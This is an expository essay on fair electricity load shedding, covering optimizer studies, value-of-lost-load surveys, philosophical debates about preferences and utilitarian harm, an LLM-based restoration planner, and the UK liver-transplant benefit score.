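Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Solving the fair electric load shedding problem in developing countries*, then gave an optimizer a similar task, with 367 simulated homes over 2,184 hours. It maximised comfort while guaranteeing every home a minimum of connected hours, comfort and supply. Under the best of the earlier rotas, every home had power for 1,764 or 1,765 hours. Under the optimizer, the gap between homes grew to 123 hours, but every home had power for longer, with the worst-off getting 1,920 hours. Ranking the two plans by envy alone would have favoured the rota. The study compared the optimizer with simpler procedures, not with the same optimizer without its guarantees, so it doesn't show how much comfort was lost by including them.

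In these studies, a home's "comfort" in a given hour is its electricity use in that hour divided by its use in its peak hour of the week. Every home therefore has a maximum of 1, whether it runs an air conditioner or just one lamp and a fridge. This stops big users from dominating the sum, but it makes homes comparable by assuming that everyone's most important hour is equally important. In 2026, Baghel and colleagues studied the same 367 homes, aimed to maximise the connected time of the least-connected home, and beat the earlier results on that measure.

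Making an allocation fairer sometimes appears to require no trade-off. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026), dividing repair areas by equity left about 2% of load unserved after a simulated month, while dividing them by distance left 12%. The distance rule was evidently a poor plan, so there was room to improve both fairness and the amount of load served. A trade-off does appear when the comparison is with a cost-minimising schedule. In *Considering fairness in the load shedding scheduling problem* (2019), Rakotonirainy, Durbach and Nyirenda could lower the economic cost of a hypothetical schedule only by making it less fair.

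### Wildfire shut-offs and the parameter beta

When fire danger is high, Californian utilities switch off some power lines so that they cannot start a fire. Many combinations of lines reduce the risk by about the same amount but black out different communities. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, choose among them by minimising

β × (load shed ÷ total demand) + (1 − β) × F

where F runs from 0 for the fairest outcome to 1 for the least fair, and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator picks. A high β favours keeping the total down and a low one favours fairness. They tried three versions of F: the largest load shed at any bus so far, the range between the largest and the smallest, and a penalty that makes it more costly to cut a bus the more it has already lost. Past losses fade by a tenth each day. Fire risk could rise by at most 5% over the plan chosen without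 regard to fairness.

Kody and colleagues simulated ten days of high fire risk in June 2021 on an artificial 73-bus grid placed in the south-western United States, with real demand and fire forecasts. Ignoring fairness, the program shed 13.7% of demand. With the penalty for repeated cuts and β = 0.75, it shed 14.7% and spread the outages much more evenly. With the range and β = 0.25, it shed 43.7%. They suspect that the program narrowed the range the easy way, by cutting more power from places that were doing well. The test grid has unusually many generators and spare lines, so the increase of only one percentage point with the repeated-cuts penalty may not carry over to a real grid. The perverse result with the range is more likely to carry over, since it comes from the formula.

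The town can use the same kind of score. Let "gap" be the difference in hours between the most and least cut feeders, and minimise

β × (cost ÷ 320,000) + (1 − β) × (gap ÷ 4)

The divisor 320,000 is the dollar cost of full rotation, and 4 is the largest possible gap. Only three plans can be best without a tie.

| Plan | Cost (dollars) | Gap (hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feeder off for one hour | 320,000 | 0 | β |
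| C and D off for two hours each | 120,000 | 2 | 0.5 − 0.125β |
| C off for four hours | 80,000 | 4 | 1 − 0.75β |

When β is below about 0.44, the outages rotate among all four feeders. Between there and 0.8, C and D are cut for two hours each, and A and B are never cut. Above 0.8, C is cut for all four hours.

In the middle range, the program has a fairness term but still assigns the whole outage to the two poorer residential districts. The gap depends only on the most and least cut feeders, so once A is spared completely, sparing B as well does not widen it. The people on oxygen in D do worse than with no fairness term, because minimising cost alone would have left them connected. Capping the Gini coefficient at 0.6 would have extended the outage to B, at an extra cost of 20,000 dollars. Faster switching would also have extended it to B. If the utility could change feeders every 20 minutes,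 the best plan for β between 0.4 and about 0.57 would cut B, C and D for 80 minutes each.

Kody's perverse result also occurs here. Suppose the shortage lasts only three hours and the program must cut power for at least three hours in total. At β = 0.25, cutting B, C and D for an hour each scores 0.28. Cutting all four for an hour each scores 0.25, which is lower, so the program chooses it. It therefore blacks out the business district for an hour after the shortage is over, only because this makes the cuts equal.

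The score also depends on the divisors. Dividing the cost by 800,000, the cost of the most expensive plan, is just as natural, but it moves the first threshold from 0.44 to 0.67. At β = 0.5 the town would then rotate all four feeders instead of cutting C and D. Worse, if a new rule barred cutting A for more than two hours, the most expensive plan would cost 520,000 and the threshold would drop to 0.57. At β = 0.6 this would flip the choice between the two plans being compared, even though neither cuts A for that long. Hall's second condition is meant to prevent this fault.

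With the original divisors, a program with a given β will spend up to 80,000 × (1 − β) ÷ β dollars to shorten the gap by an hour. That is 80,000 dollars at β = 0.5 and 20,000 at β = 0.8. A council could debate those amounts in a way it could not debate "0.5". But neither the grid's physics nor the mathematics gives a reason to prefer one amount to the other, so β has no technically correct value.

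### Language models that plan restoration

The newest systems hand part of the planning to language models. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, use several copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with its own job, to decide the order in which a damaged grid gets its power back. The aim is to maximise priority-weighted load:

P₁w₁ + P₂w₂ + … over all the loads restored

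where P₁ is the power that the first load needs and w₁ is its priority weight. This is the weighted sum again, with gains in place of losses and no term for equality. Because the weight multiplies demand, a large user counts for more than a small one of the same priority.

At each step, ordinary software lists the possible actions, such as reconnecting a load or repairing a line, and shortlists the most promising. One model proposes four to six plans, each with three to six actions, and a simulator checks them against the physics of the grid. Another model picks a plan, and the system carries out only its first action before the process starts again. A third model writes an explanation for the human operator. On three test grids, the system restored more priority-weighted load than a conventional search and two learned controllers in every setting. On the largest grid, with ten actions allowed,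 it scored 3.23 and the search scored 2.47. With fifteen actions, the gap was smaller, at 4.63 to 4.47.

The priority weights came with randomly generated test scenarios, which gave the highest weights to loads labelled critical. No model, utility, regulator or resident set the weights. That is reasonable for a test of planning skill, but it means the scores measure only how well the system pursues the weights it is given.

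Chowdhury and Li set a second group of weights themselves, in the formula that shortlists actions: 0.40 for the weighted load an action restores at once, 0.25 for the load it brings within reach, and 0.35 if it reconnects a critical load. The first two quantities are in units of power, and the third is either 1 or 0. Entering the loads in kilowatts instead of megawatts would make the first two a thousand times larger and the bonus for critical loads negligible by comparison.

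The language model that makes the final choice is instructed to prefer plans with "more critical restoration, and stronger weighted restoration", but no number sets how much of one is worth how much of the other. When one plan reconnects an extra clinic and another restores more weighted load overall, the model chooses between them. This conflict did not arise in the sample explanation that Chowdhury and Li print, because the winning plan restored a critical load and also did well on weighted load. An operator reading such explanations would learn which plan scored better, but not why a load had its weight.

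## Whose preferences count, and which ones?

Anyone setting weights must first decide who gets one. A person has *standing* in an allocation if their interests must count in it. Lacking standing is worse than having a low weight, because adjusting the weights cannot help someone who is not in the formula.

### Account holders and everyone else

A utility's records list accounts, and one account may cover a single pensioner, a family of six or a whole block of flats. Studies of what outages cost often start from these records. For its *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), the consultancy Brattle surveyed electricity customers in Texas in spring 2024 on behalf of the grid operator, ERCOT. The survey was sent only by email, and it excluded anyone with no responsibility for the household's electricity bill as well as owners answering about a property they rent out. So where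 a landlord pays for the power, neither the landlord nor the tenant could answer about that home.

Firms raise a different problem because the losses from an outage fall on their owners, staff and customers, many of whom live elsewhere. In the invented town, the 200,000 dollars an hour that an outage costs the business district, A, may include the wages of cleaners who live in the poor district, C. It may also include sales that move to shops in B, which the town does not lose. On its business form, Brattle subtracted work that the same organisation could make up later or at another of its sites, but did not ask whether a competitor would pick up the trade.

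The form covered costs at one site, such as lost operations, overtime, spoiled materials and generator fuel. These costs averaged 3,680 dollars per outage for hospitals, police and fire stations, and water works, only about twice the 1,719 dollars for a business with no critical status. That average may be a fair estimate of a water company's own costs, but it leaves out the homes without water. Suppose a pumping station on B's feeder supplies 6,000 people in villages outside the town. The villagers get their electricity from another utility, so none of the four districts' figures includes them. Unlike a program that only adds up local losses, an exemption for water works protects them.

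Medical registers leave people out in a less obvious way. Suppose 25 of the 40 people on oxygen machines in D are on the utility's register, and the other 15 never heard of it or let their doctor's certificate lapse. If the utility spares D's feeder because of the 25, the 15 keep their power too. But if those 15 lived in C, where nobody had signed up, the register would show no medical need there. The utility could estimate the number of unregistered patients on each feeder, perhaps from oxygen suppliers' records, though that would mean using medical data about people who never agreed to share it.

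### What the counting unit decides

Suppose the town's utility wants to affect as few customers as possible, and the shortage falls on a weekday afternoon. District A has 2,500 business accounts. District C has 8,000 households, but 6,000 of them live in blocks of 100 flats, each with a single landlord's meter, so C has only 2,060 accounts.

| What the program counts | A (business) | B (rich) | C (poor) | D (middling) | District it cuts |
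|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Any |
| Customer accounts | 2,500 | 4,000 | 2,060 | 5,000 | C |
| Households | 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | A |
| People present that afternoon | 15,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 11,000 | B |

The choice of row largely determines which district is chosen. Each unit has some merit. The grid is short of megawatts, but counting them gives a house with a heated pool several times the weight of a flat. Accounts are easy to count, and Britain measures its distributors' reliability by interruptions per 100 connected customers, so a distributor there has some reason to count accounts. Counting households leaves out everyone who is at work. People seem the right unit because they are the ones who can be harmed, but they are the hardest to count because they move about. By evening, many of the 15,000 people in A will be at home in C.

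### How an outage gets a price

The *value of lost load* is an estimate of what users lose in an outage, in money per unit of electricity. Planners mostly use it to decide how much to spend on power stations and wires. It is also the obvious number to give an optimizer that has to choose between feeders.

Analysts can estimate the value of lost electricity from production. If an industry uses 2,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) to make 10 million dollars' worth of goods, they value its electricity at 5,000 dollars per MWh. This takes little work because the statistics already exist, but analysts have to assume that nobody makes up the lost work afterward. Households produce nothing for sale, so analysts put a price on their lost leisure instead. If they base that price on wages, a well-paid person's evening counts for more than a low-paid person's.

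Surveys of *willingness to pay* ask what people would give to avoid an outage. Brattle offered households an imaginary backup service for a one-off fee. Those who accepted a low fee then saw a higher one, and those who refused a high fee saw a lower one. In its simplest form, the statistical model behind the estimate is

probability of buying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(V − p)))

where p is the fee, V is what avoiding the outage is worth to the household, and α is how sharply people react to the price. When the fee equals V, the household is as likely to buy as not. Brattle looked for the values of V that best fitted the answers from nearly 3,000 households, and got an average of 7.03 dollars for a one-hour outage. Businesses got a different question, which was simply how much the outage would cost them.

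*Willingness to accept* is the compensation people would want for putting up with an outage, and it is usually much higher than what they would pay to avoid one. For *Value of Lost Load to Customers* (2018), the British distributor Electricity North West asked about 5,000 households across the country for both figures. They would pay about £2,000 per MWh to avoid losing power but wanted £17,500 per MWh to accept the loss. The distributor preferred the higher figure because people feel that a reliable supply is already theirs. Budgets also limit what people can offer to pay, whereas a poor household can ask for as much compensation as a rich one. Each question also implies a view of who is entitled to the power. Asking what people would pay treats it as something they have yet to buy, but load shedding takes away a supply they already have, so willingness to accept seems the better fit.

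Brattle's results for a one-hour outage on a weekday afternoon, without warning, show how much depends on the unit.

| Type of user in Texas | Average use (kilowatts) | Loss per customer (dollars) | Customers to cut to save one megawatt | Loss per MWh (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.8 | 7 | about 560 | 3,964 |
| Small business | 1.9 | 1,268 | about 530 | 666,907 |
| Medium or large business | 326.3 | 7,413 | 3 | 22,721 |

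Large businesses lose most per customer, but small ones lose nearly 30 times as much per MWh. The last column is the relevant one for an operator who has to shed a fixed number of megawatts, because shedding one megawatt from small businesses means cutting off power to about 530 of them. The average loss across all users is $35,685 per MWh, which ERCOT recommended rounding to $35,000 for planning. Small businesses use only 3% of the electricity but account for just over half of that average.

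Households come last on both measures, but they were the only group to answer a question about willingness to pay. If the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay were the same in Texas as in Britain, a household figure based on willingness to accept would be about 35,000 dollars per MWh, and large businesses would come last. The British ratio may not apply to Texas, but it is large enough to make the order of the first and third rows doubtful.

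Dividing by the electricity lost can also mislead. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, a consultancy report for the network companies' association, gives a recent headline figure of £23,271 per MWh. It found that customers care more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but because they also use more electricity in winter, the value per MWh is lower then. A program that compared the seasons by that number would treat a winter outage as the smaller loss. Dividing by the electricity lost also affects trends. The Australian energy regulator's *Values of customer reliability 2024* gives separate figures for different groups of households. All but one had risen since 2019, which the regulator attributes partly to people being willing to pay more and partly to outages cutting off less electricity.

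### Ability to pay

An hour of electricity is worth 15 dollars to a household in B and 2.50 dollars to one in C, going by what they would pay. Roughly speaking,

willingness to pay = harm from the outage ÷ benefit of an extra dollar

The sixfold gap could come entirely from differences in harm or entirely from differences in what a dollar is worth to each household. Households in B have four times the income of those in C, so ability to pay probably explains much of the gap, though households in B may also lose the use of more appliances.

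Brattle's review of earlier studies notes that poorer households may state lower values because they have less to pay with. Electricity North West adjusted its figures for income, which put "fuel-poor" homes, those that would need to spend over 10% of their income on fuel to keep warm, at £32,500 per MWh, compared with an average of £17,500 for all households. Its companion factsheet compares two feeders with equal numbers of household customers. With one value for everybody, preventing a ten-hour outage every five years is worth £72,000 on either feeder. With values that depend on the type of household, it is worth £66,000 on one and £106,000 on the other. Without this kind of weighting for income, an allocator that minimises lost value will tend to cut off poorer households first.

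Willingness to pay hardly reflects danger to health. In Texas, households with a medical need for power would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but the gap closes as the outage gets longer. If willingness to pay reflected the danger, the gap would widen, because batteries run down. Three years after a freeze in which three-day outages helped to kill people, households would pay on average only 43.60 dollars to avoid one, or about 60 cents an hour. Brattle warns against using its figures for such long outages directly in planning. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) accepts that the usual value of lost load leaves out some harms of long interruptions, and adds ten cost factors to cover the most important.

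### Strong wishes and weak claims

Even after correcting for income, a system that allocates power by preference may favour the person who needs it less. Two equally rich neighbours may both badly want power tonight, one to run a breathing machine and the other to watch a football final. If the football fan would pay more, the system would supply the fan first.

In *Preference and urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that we don't normally compare people's claims in this way. He calls a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. His best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but he has a weaker claim to help with building it than he would have to help with getting food if he were hungry. The strength of a claim depends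 on how urgent the interest is, which people can judge without asking how intensely someone feels about it. Critical-load lists already work like this, since regulators exempted hospitals without surveying patients' willingness to pay.

Scanlon was less sure why urgency should take precedence. He found the available reasons inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if, for example, breathing machines came first because they are urgent, and "urgent" just meant "what others ought to help with first". A designer can probably manage without a better reason where nearly everyone agrees on what is urgent, as with breathing machines. The lack of one is more of a problem for heating, refrigeration or a night's takings, where people disagree.

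In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what people get themselves, from external preferences, about what others get. Counting external preferences lets some people count twice. If residents of B think that people in C don't deserve electricity, and the allocator includes that view, each resident of B has a say over their own supply and another over C's.

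Kind preferences can also distort the result. Cutting C costs 20,000 dollars an hour and cutting D costs 40,000, so the cost-minimising program cuts C. If each of the 4,000 households in B would pay 6 dollars an hour out of sympathy to keep C connected, the cost of cutting C rises by 24,000 dollars to 44,000. The program then cuts D instead, and D's residents lose power because fewer people were thinking about them.

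Sorting the two kinds of preference is hard. Someone in B whose mother is on oxygen in D wants D spared for her mother's sake, but also for her own. Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* suggests that desires differ both in what we want and in the person for whose sake we want it. That gives a principle for sorting them, but answers to a questionnaire about fees are not enough to apply it. In later research by Electricity North West, customers generally supported sharing the cost of contacting vulnerable people during an outage, once everyone's basic needs were met. They also seemed willing to pay a similar amount to get their own power back first. The wish to have one's own power back belongs in a count of losses. Support for helping vulnerable people looks more like an opinion about what the rule should be, which an allocator can respect by following such a rule, without adding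 it to anyone's losses.

The economist John Harsanyi would have left out malicious preferences, although he held that people's own wants are the final test of what is good for them. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he reasoned that we add up everyone's welfare out of goodwill toward them, and goodwill toward one person cannot require us to help that person hurt another. The spiteful resident of B keeps full standing, so the allocator still counts his need for a working fridge but ignores his wish to see C in the dark.

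### People who are used to blackouts

People can also come to want less because they have had little. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people with no hope of a better life may learn to be content with very little, and a measure based on their desires will then understate how badly off they are. An allocator could reinforce this effect. If C loses power every time, its residents may come to mind less and state a lower value for power, which would make the allocator even more likely to cut C again.

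Electricity North West appeared to find this. Households with very frequent outages valued power at only £7,000 per MWh, compared with £17,500 for households overall. People who had recently been through a large, long outage valued it at £12,000. The company suggested that frequently interrupted customers expect less or have learned to cope. It also asked whether it would be legitimate to move investment away from them because of their low valuation.

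But the £7,000 came from just 108 people. When Electricity North West studied another sample of such customers, their value was £13,736, almost the same as the £14,080 for its average household customer. Their income was only about two-thirds of the average, so adjusting for it would raise their figure. Even in the original survey, households put a higher value on their supply when they had more than six outages in three years. None of this refutes Elster or Sen, who were writing about far worse deprivation than a bad rural power line, but it does mean a designer should check before assuming that frequent outages have lowered people's stated values.

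The figure for how much a household would lose in an outage may have fallen for a good reason. A family that has bought a gas stove and a battery, for example, loses less than it used to. Its low figure is accurate, but it would be unfair to cut the family's power more often for having spent its own money to prepare.

### Who defines need?

All these arguments let someone overrule what people say they want. The obvious objection is that this is paternalist and gives power to whoever defines need. Suppose most households in C would accept an extra hour's outage in return for 10 dollars off their bill. An official who refuses because electricity is a basic need denies them something they want, and the households may know better than the official what else the money would buy. The people who define need are also not always impartial or well informed. Lincoln's list of candidates for protection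 included the State Capitol, and California's hospitals won their wider exemption by organising.

The objection is much stronger against some of these corrections than others. Adjusting for income overrules nobody, because it changes only how a dollar figure converts into a loss. Leaving out external preferences doesn't overrule anyone about their own life. Ranking by urgency does overrule people, but mostly when their wishes compete with someone else's more serious need. Correcting for adaptation is the hard case, because an official tells people they want the wrong amount of electricity for themselves. It would be safer to find out why the figure is low, and to give people better information or a real chance of reliable power before asking again.

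Taking people at their word also requires a survey they can answer. PIAC, an Australian public-interest group, objects in its *Submission to AER Values of Customer Reliability Methodology Draft Determination* (2024) that the regulator relies on a very short survey about trade-offs that even energy professionals would struggle with. If that is right, the resulting figure may not reflect anyone's considered preference, and setting it aside would be less of an insult to the people surveyed.

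A designer can combine the two approaches. The system could choose which feeders to protect based on urgency, with residents helping to define what counts as urgent. It could then use preferences to settle matters that affect only the people asked, such as whether C has its hour off at four o'clock or at nine.

### The same dispute about AI systems

Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, then adjusting the model to produce more of what they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the "preferentist" assumptions behind this method. It argues that preferences fail to capture much of what human values mean, and that there may be no common scale for weighing some values against each other. It also points out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not settle which preferences are morally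 acceptable; Harsanyi's spiteful resident, for example, could satisfy its axioms.

The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on. An allocator would then be more like a triage nurse, whose job comes with rules about what to ignore, than a shop assistant who serves whoever offers the most.

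*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this critique. It suggests that people comparing two answers usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind rather than report what they want for themselves. It adds that training data is a snapshot, so the model goes on pursuing old preferences while its users and the world change. Preference estimates for power grids have also become outdated. Britain's most commonly used value of lost load came from a 2011 study, and NERA has since found that people want less compensation for a short outage than they did then. Australia's regulator updates its values every year, but only for inflation, so the 3.81% increase in AER (2025) doesn't reflect any change in people's preferences.

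A defender of preferences can reply that negotiated standards don't avoid the problem. People come to a negotiation with preferences, and the better organised tend to get more of what they want. Someone also has to decide who is a stakeholder. If the utility invites only its account holders, it leaves out the tenants in C again.

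## Should the allocator minimise total harm?

Once a designer has decided whose losses count and how to measure them, the utilitarian rule is to choose the plan with the smallest total loss. The rule gives equal weight to equal harm, so an hour without power counts the same for the mayor as for a tenant in C if it harms them equally.

Suppose a utility plans to cut power to D for an hour, which would do 40 units of harm, and then learns that cutting power to B instead would do only 30. Anyone who wants to keep the first plan has to justify the extra 10 units of harm. They could say that people in B matter more than people in D, which few would defend in public. Or they could say that the distribution of harm matters as well as the total. A utilitarian will answer that people in D would then be suffering for the sake of a particular distribution.

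### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi, the economist who wanted to ignore malicious preferences, gave the best-known argument for the rule. In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), he imagined someone choosing for a society in which they had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. With n people, the harm this chooser can expect from a plan is

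(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) ÷ n

where h₁ is the harm to the first person, and so on. According to the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational chooser takes the plan with the lowest expected harm. Here that is also the lowest average harm, and because n is the same for every plan, it is the lowest total too. The chooser may be entirely selfish, but has no way to favour themselves.

Suppose the town's utility has ruled out cutting A, and each hour without power does the same harm to every household. B, C and D have 17,000 households between them. If the utility cuts C for all four hours, Harsanyi's chooser has an 8 in 17 chance of losing four hours, an average loss of 1.88 hours. If the outage rotates among the three districts, every household in them loses 1.33 hours. If the utility cuts B for all four hours, the chooser has a 4 in 17 chance of losing four hours, an average loss of 0.94 hours,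 so the chooser cuts B.

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that if people did not know who they would be, they would choose the rules that were best for whoever ended up worst off. They would rotate the blackouts, because then nobody would suffer more than 80 minutes. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by always avoiding the worst possible outcome, since they would have to turn down a good job in another city in case the plane crashed on the way. But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and might not have objected to a utilitarian blackout plan.

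Harsanyi also derived a sum of utilities without the imaginary lottery. In a 1955 paper, he assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that society's ranking of plans satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two plans whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank plans by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The proof does not determine the weights, so the case for equal weights still depends on the view that people count equally.

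Amartya Sen and later the economist John Weymark found a gap in both arguments. In expected utility theory, a person's utility numbers describe which gambles they would take, but need not measure how well off they are. Someone who dislikes gambling with their own welfare might prefer 80 minutes in the dark for certain to a 24% chance of four hours, even though the gamble does less harm on average. Harsanyi therefore needs a further assumption before he can call what he is adding up "harm". His equal-chance test is still a good way to catch a designer favouring their own district, but it does not prove that minimising the total is the right rule.

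### Harm is not the same as dollars

The program that cuts C because its residents would pay least to avoid an outage minimises a sum of money. A utilitarian is interested in money only as evidence of harm, and the evidence is poor when incomes differ. Economists can correct it by multiplying each household's loss by an income weight:

(40,000 ÷ household income)^η

The 40,000 dollars is the income of a household in D, used as the reference point. η (eta) measures how fast money loses value as income rises. At η = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and at η = 1 it is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The table gives the weighted loss for each hour off.

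| η | B (rich), dollars | C (poor), dollars | D (middling), dollars | District the program cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | C |
| 0.5 | 42,400 | 28,300 | 40,000 | C |
| 1 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | B |
| 1.3 | 24,400 | 49,200 | 40,000 | B |

The switch from C to B comes where 60,000 ÷ 2^η equals 20,000 × 2^η. That makes 4^η equal to 3, so η is about 0.79.

Official guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public projects puts η well above that. The British Treasury's *Green Book* (2022) uses 1.3, based on research by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), who compared people's incomes with how happy they said they were. The US government's *Circular A-4* (2023) used 1.4, but the Trump administration withdrew that version in 2025.

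At 1.3, the weights almost exactly cancel the gap between what rich and poor households in the town would pay to keep their power. A household in B would pay six times as much as one in C to keep its power for an hour, and has four times the income. Since 4^1.3 is also about 6, the program treats an hour's outage as almost equally bad for both households. It cuts power to B because B has half as many households as C.

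Few of those who price outages use such weights, though Electricity North West does. ERCOT's planning figure is an average that counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. Using one average for everybody does at least hide differences in ability to pay. Each of the town's four feeders carries 10 MW, so at a single price per megawatt-hour they would all cost the same to cut, and the program would have no basis for picking C.

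The weights apply to households, but A's losses are hard to weight because nobody knows the incomes of all the owners, workers and customers who share them. If the designer leaves A's 200,000 dollars unweighted, the choice of reference income can affect the decision. Using B's 80,000 dollars as the reference at η = 1 would double every household figure without changing A's, so cutting A would look less harmful by comparison.

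Some economists would rather leave the weights out and compensate the losers. By their own valuation, a four-hour outage costs each household in C 10 dollars and each household in B 60. If the utility cut power to C and each household in B paid 30 dollars, every household in C could receive 15. Both groups would then be better off than if the utility had cut power to B. This is a good argument where someone actually makes the payments, but without them each household in C is left 10 dollars worse off.

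### Britain's liver score

Hospitals can avoid the money problem by measuring benefit in days of life. NHS Blood and Transplant, the UK's transplant service, has done this since March 2018 with an algorithm that ranks most adults waiting for a liver. According to the charity British Liver Trust, the service considered three aims: treating the sickest first, as most national schemes do; giving each liver to whoever would live longest with it; or giving it to whoever would gain the most days of life. It chose the third. A utilitarian would also pick the third, because it counts only what the transplant adds, although transplant doctors use the word "utility" for the second.

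For each liver and each eligible patient, the program works out a Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the same five years without a transplant

The two predictions come from statistical models based on data from past patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient that the models use, including age, blood test results and tumour size, and six about the donor. The program calculates the score to five decimal places and offers the liver first to the highest-scoring patient with a suitable blood group and weight.

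The service doesn't always maximise benefit. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed, and several other small groups, are offered livers before anyone with a score. A random draw then reserves one liver in ten for patients with "variant syndromes" (less common reasons for needing a transplant), and the program ranks these patients by waiting time. The scheme covers only livers from donors who died of brain injuries, about half the total. The rest go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient.

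The five-year limit (1,826 days) greatly affected the scores. Within that limit, the models predicted nearly equal survival with a transplant for patients assessed in Edinburgh, about 1,599 days for those aged 60 or over and about 1,573 for those aged 25 to 49. Without a transplant, they predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The typical older patient therefore scored 1,317 and the typical younger one 706, although the two groups were level on standard measures of liver disease.

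The National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) counts only the first five years of survival. Suppose a liver would let a 30-year-old live another 35 years and a 65-year-old another 12. If each would survive without a transplant for as long as the models predict for their age group, the younger patient gains about 33 years and the older one about 11, but the older one gets the liver because they gain more within the first five years. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups object that the cap underestimates the benefit to younger people. They attribute the cap to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began.

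The prediction of survival without a transplant is also uncertain. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, reports that few patients are still waiting after two years, so there was little data on survival beyond that point. Doctors had also tended to transplant the sickest patients, which removed them from the data just when they were likely to die. The service's statisticians gave the remaining patients extra weight to correct for this, and used a simulated survival curve for the later years.

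The Financial Times brought these problems to public attention in November 2023 by reporting the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had found out about the score by accident. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. The transplant service replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. The essay *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* criticises the algorithm but accepts that it saves more lives than the system it replaced.

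The service's own monitoring figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6 to 12%. The later years include the pandemic, and a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened under the old rules. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, simulates how different rules would have shared out livers among the same past patients. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the benefit rule led to fewer deaths on the waiting list and more total years of life in simulations.

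*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) found that adding liver cancer to a simulated patient's record lowered their chance of being offered a liver. The transplant service updated the models in October 2022, partly because cancer patients were getting few offers. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital.

In 2025 the service's review committee drafted recommendations for a larger change: a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, and a way for patients to appeal. PSC Support welcomes these recommendations in *NLOS* but warns that the service had left earlier agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementation would follow. In July 2026, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers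 in the United Kingdom* still described the benefit score as the current rule. The service has moved faster on hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children will have much higher priority for adult donor hearts from December 2026, after a campaign by doctors and families.

Much of the criticism of the liver score is that it measures benefit badly, and a utilitarian can accept that criticism. Counting survival beyond five years would help younger patients. So would counting quality of life, since some patients told PSC Support that they had been too ill to work for years while they waited, and one had planned suicide. But a lifetime horizon would put many older patients at the back of the queue and require predictions decades ahead. Other complaints would remain however well the score measured benefit. For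 example, a patient who has waited three years gets no credit for it. The British Liver Trust explains that this is because research found that counting waiting time didn't serve any of the three aims.

### The same district every time

Minimising total harm can put the burden on the same people repeatedly. With income weights at η = 1, the town's program cuts B's power for all four hours. If the same shortage occurs on ten evenings, B loses power for 40 hours while C and D lose none. B's residents are rich, but they could fairly ask why the cuts are never shared.

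A utilitarian can reply that the program has the wrong figures. Four hours without power is usually more than four times as bad as one, because food spoils, batteries run down and houses get cold. Suppose harm rises with the square of the time off. Cutting B for four hours then does 30,000 × 16 = $480,000 of weighted harm. Cutting B for two hours and C and D for one hour each does 120,000 + 40,000 + 40,000 = $200,000, the least of any plan that switches on the hour. The same plan is still the best if harm rises only as the time off to the power 1.2.

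The same reasoning applies across evenings. Suppose each evening without power makes the next one 10% worse for that district, because savings run out and freezers are already empty. B still has the lowest weighted loss on the first four evenings, so the allocator cuts its power each time. By the fifth, B's weighted loss has risen to about 43,900 dollars an hour, above the 40,000 for C and D, and from then on the cuts rotate among the three districts. Kody and colleagues' penalty for repeated cuts, added for fairness, would work in much the same way.

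In Brattle's Texas survey, the amount households said they would pay to avoid an outage rose far more slowly than the outage's length. A program that used those answers to minimise total harm would therefore keep the power off in one district rather than rotate outages among districts. To show that minimising harm favours rotation, the designer needs evidence of actual damage, such as illness and spoiled food, instead of what people say they would pay.

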